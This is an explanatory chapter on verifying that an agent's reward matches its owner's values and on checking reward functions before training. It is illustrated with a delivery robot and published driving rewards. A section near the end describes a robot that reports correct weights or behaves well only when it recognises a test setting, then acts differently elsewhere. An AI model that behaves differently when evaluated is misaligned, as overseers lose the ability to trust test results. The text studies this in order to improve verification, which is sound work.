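For the delivery robot, three features are enough: whether it reaches the goal, whether it breaks, and how many steps it takes. The owner's weights are w = (10, −50, −1). Each way of acting at the depot has expected feature counts:

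| Action at the depot | Goal | Broken | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Short route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wait once, then long route | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5 |

Multiplying a row by the weights and adding up gives the expected return, so to compare two actions it is enough to subtract their rows. Long against short gives (0.09, −0.09, 3), and leaving now against waiting gives (0, 0, −1). A robot with weights w′ prefers the long route to both alternatives if

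$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & -0.09 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} w' > 0$$

in both rows. The first row is the 33.3 condition again, and the second requires a positive step cost.

The weights (10, −50, −2) give 0.9 + 4.5 − 6 = −0.6 in the first row, so that robot fails. The weights (100, 0, −1) give 6 and 1, so that robot passes, although it gives breaking no weight. It takes the safer route because its weight on delivery is so high.

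In a larger environment, there is one row for every state s, every action a that is optimal there under the person's reward, and every action b that is not. The row is

$$\Phi(s, a) - \Phi(s, b)$$

where Φ(s, a) stands for the expected feature counts, discounted if the task is, when the agent takes a in s and follows the person's optimal policy afterwards. Each row cuts the space of possible weights in half. The region that survives all the cuts is the aligned reward polytope.

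Weights inside the polytope guarantee alignment. If the person has a single best action in every state, the rows mean that a robot following her policy would do worse by departing from it even once. A standard result of dynamic programming implies that no other policy does as well, so a rational robot must follow hers. If some of her actions tie, the tester has to check the rows for every way of breaking those ties later in the run, because actions that are equally good under her reward may not be equally good under the robot's.

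With 100 states, four actions and one good action per state, the list has 300 rows, but many repeat each other or follow from others. A linear program can check whether the remaining rows already imply a given row. If they do, the tester can drop that row.

### An aligned robot that fails the test

The polytope may leave out some aligned robots. Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B and prefers both to C. If each option is its own feature, her weights could be (1, 1, 0), and the rows are (1, 0, −1) for A against C and (0, 1, −1) for B against C. A robot with weights (2, 0, 1) ranks A above C above B. It always chooses A, which suits her, but it fails the test because it scores −1 on the second row.

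So the condition is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. The test can reject an aligned robot, but it never passes a misaligned one. If the person has only one optimal action in each state, the test can't reject an aligned robot either, because every row then compares that action with a worse one, and an aligned robot must satisfy every row.

### Four kinds of question

Brown and colleagues' first theorem lists four kinds of access to a rational robot that make efficient exact verification possible.

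The simplest is to ask for the weights. This takes one question, and the tester does the rest by multiplying.

If the robot can only report its reward in individual states, the tester recovers the weights by solving linear equations. She needs to ask about states with linearly independent feature vectors, and the number of states she needs equals the rank of the feature matrix. This takes at most one question per feature, and three questions are enough for the delivery robot.

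A robot may instead report values, that is, how much return it expects. The tester can convert these into rewards with the Bellman equation

$$R'(s) = Q^*_{R'}(s, a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, V^*_{R'}(s')$$

where Q* is the expected return after taking a in s and V* the expected return from the next state. Each reward costs one question about Q* and one about V* for every possible next state. With k independent features and at most d next states per action, k(d + 1) questions are enough. Three features and two possible outcomes make at most nine.

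In the fourth kind of question, the tester asks the robot which of two runs it prefers. Each answer places the robot's weights on one side of a plane, and the tester needs enough answers to confine them to the polytope. In a deterministic environment, each row of the matrix is the difference between two runs, so one comparison per remaining row is enough. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld island that has a goal and ordinary ground, with water around it. Two comparisons are enough there. The robot must prefer reaching the goal to walking further, and must prefer walking further to entering the water.

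With chance involved, the rows are averages, and no single run delivers 0.99 of a parcel. The owner can still get close. She asks the robot whether it would rather deliver after 35 steps or break down after one. A preference for delivery implies

$$g + b > 34c$$

in terms of the goal reward, the breakdown penalty and the step cost. Then she asks whether it would rather deliver in four steps or in five. Preferring four means c is positive, and the two answers together imply the 33.3 condition. The test wrongly rejects only robots whose ratio of g + b to c lies between 33.3 and 34, or is exactly 34 if the robot calls the first comparison a tie.

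### When the robot reveals only its actions

Many robots can't report their weights, rewards or values, so a tester can only put them in a situation and see what they do. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such tests can verify alignment exactly.

The depot is enough to see why. Take a robot whose own step cost is 1.8, so that both routes tie, and which picks the short one with a small probability p. It is perfectly rational by its own lights. By the owner's it is not exactly aligned, since it sometimes takes a route that is worse by 2.4. If she asks n times what it would do, it answers "long route" every time with probability

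$$(1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a robot takes the long route except with probability p on each question. If p is one in 100,000, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of taking the long route on every question in a thousand-question test. Any such test that always passes a robot which only takes the long route will therefore pass this one at least 99 per cent of the time. Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of questions there is a smaller p that makes the robot just as likely to pass.

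The theorem matters much less than it sounds if the owner can tolerate a small loss. Suppose she tolerates a loss of 1 at the depot. A robot that loses more than that must choose something other than the long route at least 42 per cent of the time, whether it takes the short route, waits or mixes the two. Such a robot would answer six independent questions correctly less than 4 per cent of the time, so six correct answers establish ε-value alignment at the depot with more than 95 per cent confidence.

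A short test is harder to design for a real environment, which has so many states that asking six times in each would take too long. Brown and colleagues study three rules for choosing where to ask.

- The critical-state heuristic selects states where the best action is worth much more than the average action, by some threshold.
- The machine-teaching heuristic borrows an algorithm for picking the fewest demonstrations that would teach a learner the person's reward, and asks the robot what it would do in the states along those demonstrations.
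- The polytope heuristic takes the rows that remain after pruning and asks for an action in the state each row came from.

In all three heuristics, the robot passes if each of its answers is optimal under the person's reward. An exactly aligned robot never fails, because it gives only optimal answers. The only possible error is that a misaligned robot passes by happening to answer correctly, and the heuristics differ in how this can occur.

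At the depot, the three actions are worth 5.4, 4.4 and 3 to the owner, so the best action is about 1.13 above the average of 4.27. With a threshold of 1, the critical-state heuristic includes the question about the depot, which is the only one that matters, but with a threshold of 1.2 it omits that question and every robot passes. The other two heuristics don't have a threshold that could be set incorrectly.

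The polytope heuristic needs fewer questions than the critical-state heuristic when situations repeat. In a building with fifty junctions that all offer the same choice between the goal and a stairwell, the fifty rows are identical, and the polytope heuristic keeps only one. The critical-state heuristic includes a question for each junction. If the robot is rational, forty-nine of these questions are redundant, because its reward weights determine all the answers. But if it is a neural network that learned forty-nine junctions well and one badly, all fifty must be tested to be sure of finding the bad one. The importance-driven testing of Pranger and colleagues would find it, because it needs no assumption about why the policy acts as it does.

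Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, re-implemented the method with some help from the original code. They added larger action sets and rewards that depend non-linearly on the features, and report high accuracy with few false positives or false negatives across the algorithms and heuristics. This makes it unlikely that the gridworld results come from a quirk of the original program. However, researchers can tell that the error rates are low only because they can compute the right answer for every state in a gridworld.

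### People who cannot state their weights

The discussion so far has assumed that the person knows her own reward function. Most people couldn't write down how many metres of lane drift are as bad as one near miss, but they can look at two short drives and say which is better. Brown and colleagues build tests from such preferences in a simulated driving task. Each preference gives some information about the weights in the person's reward function. It can also serve as a test question, which the robot answers correctly if it prefers the same drive.

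Several of these tests classified robots with 100 per cent accuracy. One used just six questions, selected from 100 elicited preferences. A test can be this short because most comparisons follow from a few others. If somebody prefers a safe drive to one that scrapes a wall, learning that she also prefers it to one that hits the wall adds little.

In a pilot with labels from real people, accuracy was 72 per cent. How much better this is than guessing depends on what share of the robots was aligned, but it is a large drop either way. One possible reason is that a wrong label puts a person's true weights on the wrong side of a plane, so a robot that shares her weights exactly will fail that question. Pruning doesn't remove the mistake, because correct answers all agree with her true weights and can never make a wrong one redundant. If one label in twenty is wrong, a random set of six contains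 at least one wrong label about 26 per cent of the time. A tester can reduce the damage by discarding pairs that the person finds almost equally good, where mistakes are most likely, but this makes the test coarser.

A robot that learns its reward from a person has a version of the same problem. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the robot a way to determine whether it has seen enough demonstrations. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, and uses it to compute high-confidence bounds on how well its policy performs. The paper tests this method in four simulated domains, and in two with human demonstrations. The robot can request more examples before anybody tests it, but its bounds depend on its model of how people demonstrate, so an owner who wants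 independent evidence still has to test the robot herself.

### Two questions for every environment

Passing the test at the depot is weak evidence that a robot is aligned elsewhere. Suppose the robot with weights (100, 0, −1) is at a site where the only route takes one step and breaks the robot half the time, and where it may also abandon the delivery without penalty. Setting out is worth 5 − 25 − 1 = −21 to the owner, so she would abandon the delivery. The robot would set out, because its own weights value doing so at 49.

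Brown and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a test of constant length can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Two queries are enough if the tester can design the test environments.

A construction with gambles shows how so few can do so much. Suppose rewards belong to states, with 10 per step at the goal, −50 per step when broken and −1 per step on the road. For each state, find the probability α at which a gamble between the best and the worst state is worth exactly as much as the state itself. On the road,

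$$-1 = 10\alpha - 50(1 - \alpha), \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha = \tfrac{49}{60} \approx 0.817$$

In every state of the first test environment, the robot can either stay there forever or gamble. The gamble takes it to the best state forever with probability α − 0.01, and otherwise to the worst state forever. In the second environment, the probability is α + 0.01. Both probabilities are kept between 0 and 1. A robot with the owner's values stays on the road in the first environment, where the gamble averages −1.6 per step, and gambles in the second, where it averages −0.4. A robot with a step cost of 2 chooses the gamble in both environments and fails the test. So does the robot with weights (100, 0, −1), for which the gamble is worth about 80 per step.

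A robot that answers correctly in every state of both environments has a reward function that, once rescaled and shifted to the owner's range, is within 0.6 of hers everywhere. In any environment with these states, its policy then loses at most

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6}{1 - \gamma}$$

by her measure. With γ = 0.9 that is 12, on a scale where the best and worst conceivable returns are 600 apart.

Counting only two queries somewhat understates the work, because each query means learning the robot's whole policy in an environment. With 10,000 states, the two queries contain 20,000 answers. The tester also needs complete control over where the robot's actions lead, including gambles that can leave it permanently broken, though she might have that control in a simulator. The robot must also work out a new optimal policy for whatever environment she describes, so the test suits a planning system but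 not a network trained for one depot. If the robot could report its reward weights, one question would also be enough for every environment, because any positive multiple of the owner's weights gives the same optimal policies as hers.

### Robots that answer one way and act another

Asking for an agent's reward weights makes a very short test because, if we assume the agent is rational, we can infer its behaviour from its values. That inference can fail even when no one has bad intentions. Suppose the engineers trained the delivery robot on the owner's exact reward, but training got stuck on the short route. The robot reports its weights as (10, −50, −1) and passes the test, then takes the short route and breaks one time in ten. A single question about what it would do at the depot would have revealed the problem.

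A subtler failure occurs when the robot's reward function includes a feature that the owner's lacks. Suppose an earlier customer added a 3-point bonus for passing his shop, which is on the short route, and nobody removed it. The short route is now worth 6 points to the robot and the long one 5.4. The robot's weights for the goal, the breakdown and the steps still match the owner's exactly, so it passes a test that covers only these features.

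Questions about actions avoid both problems as long as the robot acts the same way in use as in the test, but it might not. A robot that has learned to recognise the inspector's yard, perhaps only because it was penalised more often there, may take the long route in the yard and the short one everywhere else. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a finite behavioural test does not show how a system behaves outside the test's conditions. If behaviour depends on cues that an evaluation is under way, asking more questions under the same cues does not show what the robot does without them.

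A formal version appears in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which defines a verifier whose verdict depends only on an agent's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. The verifier is "faithful" if it accepts every agent that behaves correctly on all of those inputs. A faithful verifier therefore also accepts an agent that behaves correctly on those inputs and badly on all others. Brown and colleagues' theorem about sampled actions relied on rare random choices, but this result applies even to a completely predictable agent.

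Neither result rules out verification for restricted classes of agent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same point about the computational hardness results it reviews, which count against a general procedure for open-ended conditions but leave room for narrower ones. A rational robot whose reward has three known features belongs to a very narrow class, and one question is enough to verify it. The owner's difficulty is finding out whether her robot belongs to that class. It is probably best to combine the tests by asking for the weights, where they exist, and then watching the robot in the states where those weights most strongly predict what it will do. A mismatch shows that the rationality assumption is false for this robot or that its reward has a feature missing from the list.

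### Asking for explanations

A failed test does not show the owner how to fix the robot. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024), in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, list this as a gap in value alignment verification and propose REVEALE, a method that also corrects the reward.

The paper's example is a car that learned from drivers who always stopped for people walking dogs. At least four reward functions fit this behavior equally well: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for every object, including plastic bags. The third is the intended one. If the car has learned the second, it may not stop for a dog without a person, a case that never appears in the training data.

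The tester asks the car to explain its reward in a familiar scene, a person with dogs. The car returns a number and the contribution of each feature: 0.5 for the combination of pedestrian and dogs, but only 0.15 for dogs alone. A person, or a program standing in for one, rejects this explanation and picks the better of two alternatives. REVEALE rules out every reward function that conflicts with the choice, and repeats this until a reward function passes all the questions. It can therefore find a mistake about lone dogs without showing the car a lone dog. Asking what the car would do in the same scene could not reveal that mistake, because all four reward functions make the car stop.

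For rewards that are weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues report that one correct explanation of a certain type is enough to recover the intended reward. The explanation in question is the gradient of the reward with respect to the features, and for a weighted sum the gradient is the list of weights. The robot's gradient explanation is therefore the same thing as an answer to Brown and colleagues' first kind of question. If the person can only rank random pairs of explanations, removing a share x of the ambiguity takes about

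$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x}$$

rankings, or seven for 99 per cent. In five small test domains, the corrected rewards predicted rankings of new runs better than methods without explanations did, and in most of the domains the gradient-based explanations led to safer runs. The method needs a critic who can tell a good explanation from a bad one, and it checks the reward, so a policy that fails to optimise that reward would slip past it as well.

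### Sampling requirements instead of assuming a reward

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the three people who proposed the alignment verifier in 2020, have since given up on a single true reward function. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) represents what a person wants as a large population of separate requirements. Each has a loss to measure, a distribution of situations to measure it in, and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern ordinary traffic and another the collision rate in hazardous scenes. Once the car meets a requirement, doing even better on it brings no extra credit, so smooth driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian.

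The tester draws fresh requirements that nobody used in training and checks how the finished agent does on them. This needs no assumption that the agent is rational, has a reward function or shares anybody's features. It needs many more questions. The quantity that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimate is the average squared amount by which the agent exceeds the thresholds, compared between the training requirements and the whole population. With losses between 0 and 1, their simplest method gets within ε of the true difference, with confidence 1 − δ, from

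$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

fresh requirements with about 1/ε examples each, and as many examples again from the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 3,506 requirements and 70,120 examples.

Even that measurement is coarse. An agent that met all its training requirements but missed every new threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared excess of 0.09, which an error of 0.1 could hide completely. For ε = 0.01, the method takes about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. It needs so many examples partly because small samples introduce a bias. If an agent fails a task half the time and so exactly meets a threshold of one half, it will appear to violate the threshold slightly on any small sample, and averaging over more requirements doesn't remove the effect. A second method assesses many requirements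 roughly and a few precisely, so the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

Writing 350,000 requirements by hand is impractical, so a program would have to generate them. The guarantee would then cover the population of requirements that the program generates, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that this population may not capture what people want.

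## How can a reward function be checked before an agent is trained on it?

As soon as a robot's owner has written down the reward values, she can calculate what each kind of run would earn, without a trained agent or a learning algorithm. This can reveal a bad reward earlier than an alignment test, which examines a finished robot.

### Comparing runs that everyone ranks the same way

The designer starts by listing a few runs that anyone would rank in the same order from best to worst, and adding up the rewards of each. If a worse run earns more than a better one, the reward function has a flaw. Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows for finding misalignment. In his example, a car earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes progress for four steps and then crashes earns 3, while a parked car earns 0, even though crashing is worse than staying parked.

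The delivery robot's default reward also fails such a test. Suppose the owner collects any robot still waiting at the depot after a while.

| Run | Return |
|---|---|
| Delivers by the short route | 9 |
| Delivers by the long route | 6 |
| Waits 20 steps, is collected intact | −20 |
| Breaks on the short route | −51 |
| Breaks on the long route | −54 |
| Waits 60 steps, is collected intact | −60 |

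Most of this order is sensible, but a robot that breaks on its first step gets more reward than an intact one that has waited for 60 steps. The default numbers make a breakdown on the short route exactly as bad as 51 steps of waiting. Any penalty per step makes a long enough delay worse than a breakdown, so the owner has to decide whether 51 steps is the right threshold. The flaw is harmless at her own depot because the long route is still optimal. But if every route at another site were certain to break the robot, and she came to collect it after 60 steps, the optimal policy would be to set out and break down rather than wait.

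The same comparison can expose a flaw in a single term of a reward. Knox and colleagues consider a term that rewards a car for the share of its route it completes. Under this term, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, even though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

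### Finding the indifference point

Some flaws appear only when chance is involved, as with Knox's returns of +10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. To find out how much risk such a reward allows, the designer looks for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$0 = 10p - 50(1 - p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

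Under this reward, driving beats staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. The two options earn the same expected reward when the share of trips completed without a crash, p, is 5/6. Knox and colleagues call this value the indifference point and convert it into a distance to compare with human driving. At that point, the car completes five trips for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through a sixth trip, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per collision, or 55 kilometres if a trip is 10 kilometres long.

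The same calculation can be used to choose the penalty. If the owner of the car wants to allow at most one crash per 100,000 successful trips, the penalty must be 100,000 times the reward for success, or 1,000,000. Knox warns that this choice can be undone by clipping, which some training programs use to limit every reward to a fixed range and keep learning stable. If that range runs from −1 to 1, the penalty of 1,000,000 and the reward of 10 both become 1, and driving is worthwhile even for a car that crashes on almost half its trips.

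Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every term of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a trip is worth 20 dollars to its passengers and nothing else matters, the reward breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips. An owner can judge whether that death rate is acceptable more easily than she can judge a penalty of 50.

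### What published driving rewards allow

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to rewards that other researchers had used for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 publications. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, 13 in total, and six papers from respected venues devoted to driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for exhaustive analysis. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length, so they got the missing details for the other nine from the papers' authors.

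Knox and colleagues checked ten reward functions for autonomous driving by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They could make the calculation for nine of the ten, and seven of those gave the crashing drive more reward. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, they report that each metre of progress adds 1 point and the greatest possible collision damage subtracts 0.00002. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore keeps about 500 points. In another reward, a collision subtracts 10 points and overtaking a car adds 0.5, so overtaking twenty cars offsets one collision.

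The two rewards that ranked the drives correctly failed the test of risk. One of them, for crossing intersections, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A car that stands still until the 20-second limit therefore loses 1 point. Ignoring the time spent crossing, trying to cross scores better on average than standing still if there are more than 4.5 successes per collision. Where something blocks the driver's view, the limit is 60 seconds, so standing still loses 3 points and trying to cross is better above 1.75 successes per collision. The longer limit was presumably meant to allow more caution, but it makes riskier crossings worthwhile under this reward.

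For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans drive per police-reported collision. Their least safe benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they put at 37 times that of the age group. Even the strictest of the nine rewards made driving worthwhile for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as this drunk driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. The human figures leave out unreported collisions, but these could hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

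These calculations ignore discounting, although training in nearly all the papers used it. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash one minute away counts for about 0.2 per cent of its penalty. A designer should repeat the check with the discount factor the agent will use.

A researcher might defend low collision penalties by arguing that high ones stop an agent from learning. If a completed trip earns +10 and a crash earns −50, a beginner that crashes once in five trips averages −2 per trip and does better by staying parked. Yet this penalty is still far too lenient for public roads. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

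### Separating outcomes from advice

The next check is to go through the reward term by term and determine whether each term measures an outcome that somebody cares about or guides the agent toward achieving one. Terms that guide the agent are reward shaping, and they can change which policy is optimal unless they have a safe form, such as one derived from a potential function.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers used shaping. Two more arguably did, and the other four did not. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake or avoid changing lanes. These behaviours are usually part of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

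Of the 13 papers that used reward shaping, eight were among the ten that Knox and colleagues analysed closely. None of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Two acknowledged using shaping, and one of those reported that it had a harmful effect, keeping the car in the middle of the track when a better racing line was available. Knox and colleagues advise designers to write the true reward first, keep any shaping in a separate function, and report both returns. If the shaped return rises during training while the true return stalls, the shaping is probably at fault.

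Two further checks, for missing terms and redundant terms, only give warnings. If a term is missing, the reward doesn't depend on the outcome that term would cover, just as the delivery robot's reward doesn't depend on pedestrians. Redundant terms count an outcome twice. For example, if one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, damage to the car in a collision is penalised twice. Removing the repair term would also remove the incentive to avoid wear, so the designer has to take the cost of repairs out of the collision term instead.

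### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A designer who has to choose between two imperfect rewards needs to know which is closer to the owner's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. The owner compares pairs of runs, or pairs of policies with random outcomes, and the designer compares the same pairs by expected return. The coefficient is

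$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, Q the number on which they are opposed, X₀ the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only for the owner. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that the rankings are reversed. Statisticians know this measure as Kendall's tau-b.

Suppose the delivery owner ranks five policies from best to worst: the long route, dawdling before the long route, a coin toss between the routes, the short route, and waiting forever. The default reward ranks dawdling below both the coin toss and the short route, reversing two of the ten pairs, so P = 8, Q = 2 and σ = 0.6.

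| Reward | P | Q | X₀ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 goal, −50 broken, −0.5 per step | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 goal, nothing else | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| +10 goal, −50 broken, −1 per step | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| +10 goal, −50 broken, −2 per step | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient correctly ranks the reward with a step cost of 2 last. But it scores the reward with no step cost well above the default. A robot trained with no step cost has no reason to hurry, while one trained to the optimum of the default reward takes the long route immediately. The coefficient weights every pair of policies equally, so a disagreement about two mediocre policies lowers σ as much as one about the best policy. Equal weighting suits an agent that will learn while in use. A designer who cares only about the final policy should check the top of the ranking separately.

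The choice of runs also affects the result. If the owner ranks only the long route, the short route and waiting forever, the default reward scores 1 and the disagreement about dawdling never appears. The paper recommends using runs that show clearly different behaviour. In its experiments, these came from agents partly trained on different rewards. In its test domain, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200.

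The paper tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and should be hungry for as little time as possible. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. They did this under three conditions, seeing the reward functions alone, with the coefficient, and with the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

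When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They picked correctly 93 per cent of the time when they also had the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they had the plot as well. Their reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both. They also worked faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times did not include producing the ranking.

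The ranking came from how long the agent spent without hunger, not from a human expert. The study later used the same measure to judge which reward had trained better agents. It therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but not what happens when an expert ranks runs carelessly or misreports what she wants. According to the paper, the coefficient could mislead the designer in those cases.

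### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

A designer may trust a reward that gives feedback too rarely for an agent to learn from, and want to know whether a more helpful substitute is equivalent to it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* points to two distances for comparing reward functions directly, one by Adam Gleave and colleagues (2021) and the other by Blake Wulfe and colleagues (2022). Potential-based shaping does not change either distance, and both need a trusted reward as the reference.

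Gleave's distance, called EPIC, first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big]$$

S and S' are random states and A is a random action, drawn from distributions that the user chooses. If somebody has added a potential to R, all the potential terms cancel and C(R) stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and sets the distance to

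$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor have a distance of 0 between them, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

EPIC's randomly sampled states can form impossible transitions, such as a jump from the goal to a breakdown, where a learned reward may give meaningless values. Wulfe's distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay close to transitions that can occur. EPIC can also distinguish between rewards that are equivalent in practice. Suppose an agent taking the short route arrives with probability 0.9 and breaks down with probability 0.1. If the owner adds 1 to the reward for arriving by that route and 9 to the penalty for breaking down on it, every policy's expected return stays the same, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. EPIC generally still gives a positive distance because the reward's values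 on individual transitions have changed.

In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a third family of distances, STARC, which average over the possible next states and so give a distance of 0 in this case. Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance gives an upper bound on regret, under conditions on how the transitions are sampled. The support for DARD is experimental. STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. A small distance rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that some policy scores at least as well under the substitute but much worse under the trusted reward. EPIC can't give such a lower bound, because its distance can be positive when the worst-case regret is zero.

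### Model checking the reward

Reward functions are also software, and complicated ones contain bugs. In *MoveMo*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues write the reward as a set of state machines, one for each goal, and check them with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. For a simulated racing car, one machine tracks whether the car is in the centre of the road, near the edge or off the road, and gives a reward for each state. Other machines handle speed, damage, getting stuck and nearby cars.

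The designer then writes requirements in a temporal logic, for example

$$\text{AG}\big(\text{straight road} \wedge \text{speed more than 10 km/h below target} \Rightarrow \text{speed reward} < 0\big)$$

where AG means "in every state of every run". Uppaal tries every combination of sensor values, after the designer has divided each sensor's range into steps, and returns a counterexample if the requirement fails. The racing model had six machines with 21 states in total. A further tool, Larva, runs a translated version of the verified machines alongside the agent and issues its rewards.

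Mallozzi and colleagues say the checks helped them fix mistakes in their reward, but they do not list the mistakes. Their second published requirement shows how a specification can also be wrong. It requires the total reward to be positive when the car is centred, undamaged and close to its target speed. But the printed condition combines a speed error below 10 with a speed more than 10 below the target. If both expressions refer to the same gap, no state satisfies the condition, so any reward meets the requirement. A designer can guard against this by also using the model checker to test whether the condition can ever occur.

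The requirements in the paper concern the reward at a single moment, so checking them does not reveal bad trade-offs. For example, the delivery robot's reward meets the requirement "A breakdown always gives a negative reward" whether the step penalty is 1 or 2, but the long route is optimal only when the penalty is 1.

In the racing simulator, an agent trained on the verified reward completed 20 laps after 2.1 hours on average, compared with 3.4 hours for one trained on an existing reward, and spent 84 per cent of its time in the centre of the road rather than 61 per cent. With opponents on the track, the first agent was only slightly faster, at 12.0 hours compared with 13.1, and got stuck more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the new reward also had more terms. Several of those terms, such as the one for staying in the centre, are the kind of advice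 that Knox and colleagues warn about.

### From objectives to weights

Two proposals from 2026 aim to construct a reward systematically, so that later checks have fewer flaws to find. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August, has the designer first ask why each objective matters. For example, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both serve the fundamental objective of minimising cost. The designer then finds measurable outcomes for each fundamental objective.

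Many of these outcomes overlap, so the framework arranges them in a causal graph and selects a subset that takes little effort to measure and accounts for the rest. The selection covers an outcome if it includes that outcome or covers all of its direct causes. Suppose the delivery owner cares about repair bills, which depend on breakdowns, and customer satisfaction, which depends on breakdowns and delivery time. Detecting a breakdown and timing a delivery each take 1 unit of effort, reading repair bills takes 2, and surveying customers takes 5. The selection that covers both bills and satisfaction with the least effort is breakdowns and delivery time, which take 2 units in total. For larger graphs, the paper shows that finding this selection is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

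Measuring an outcome's causes instead of the outcome saves money but can reintroduce reward shaping. The paper itself lists peak acceleration and jerk as measures for "minimise collisions". A car that avoids hard braking to score well on these measures may hit something it could have missed.

Finally, the framework fits the weights by asking the owner to compare invented runs. Suppose, ignoring the step cost, that a delivery earns a reward of 10 and the breakdown penalty b is between 0 and 1,024. The designer asks the owner whether she would accept one breakdown in exchange for 51.2 deliveries, rounding the number to make it easier to imagine. If she refuses, b is above 512. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers locate b to within 1. With n weights, the number of questions grows as n log κ, where κ increases with the precision required.

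The method assumes that the causal relations are known, that a weighted sum can express what the owner wants, and that she answers correctly. Because each question is chosen to split the weights that remain possible, her answers can never contradict each other. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it also prevents the method from detecting a wrong answer. If the true penalty is 500 and she wrongly refuses the first exchange, the method discards the true value and ends up at about 512, even if all her later answers are correct. The paper proves its results about the algorithms but reports no experiments or user studies.

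### Preferences over imagined runs

In September, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a related method called EARS in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. It is meant for tasks where collecting examples by trying out bad policies would be slow or dangerous. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write code for a small set of reward features, each with a plausible range. EARS then draws random totals for these features and treats each set of totals as an imagined run. For a pandemic policy, one run might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown.

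In EARS, a labeller says which of two imagined runs is better. EARS picks the pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions differ most, and varies at most two features within a pair to keep the comparison simple. It then fits one weight per feature to the answers.

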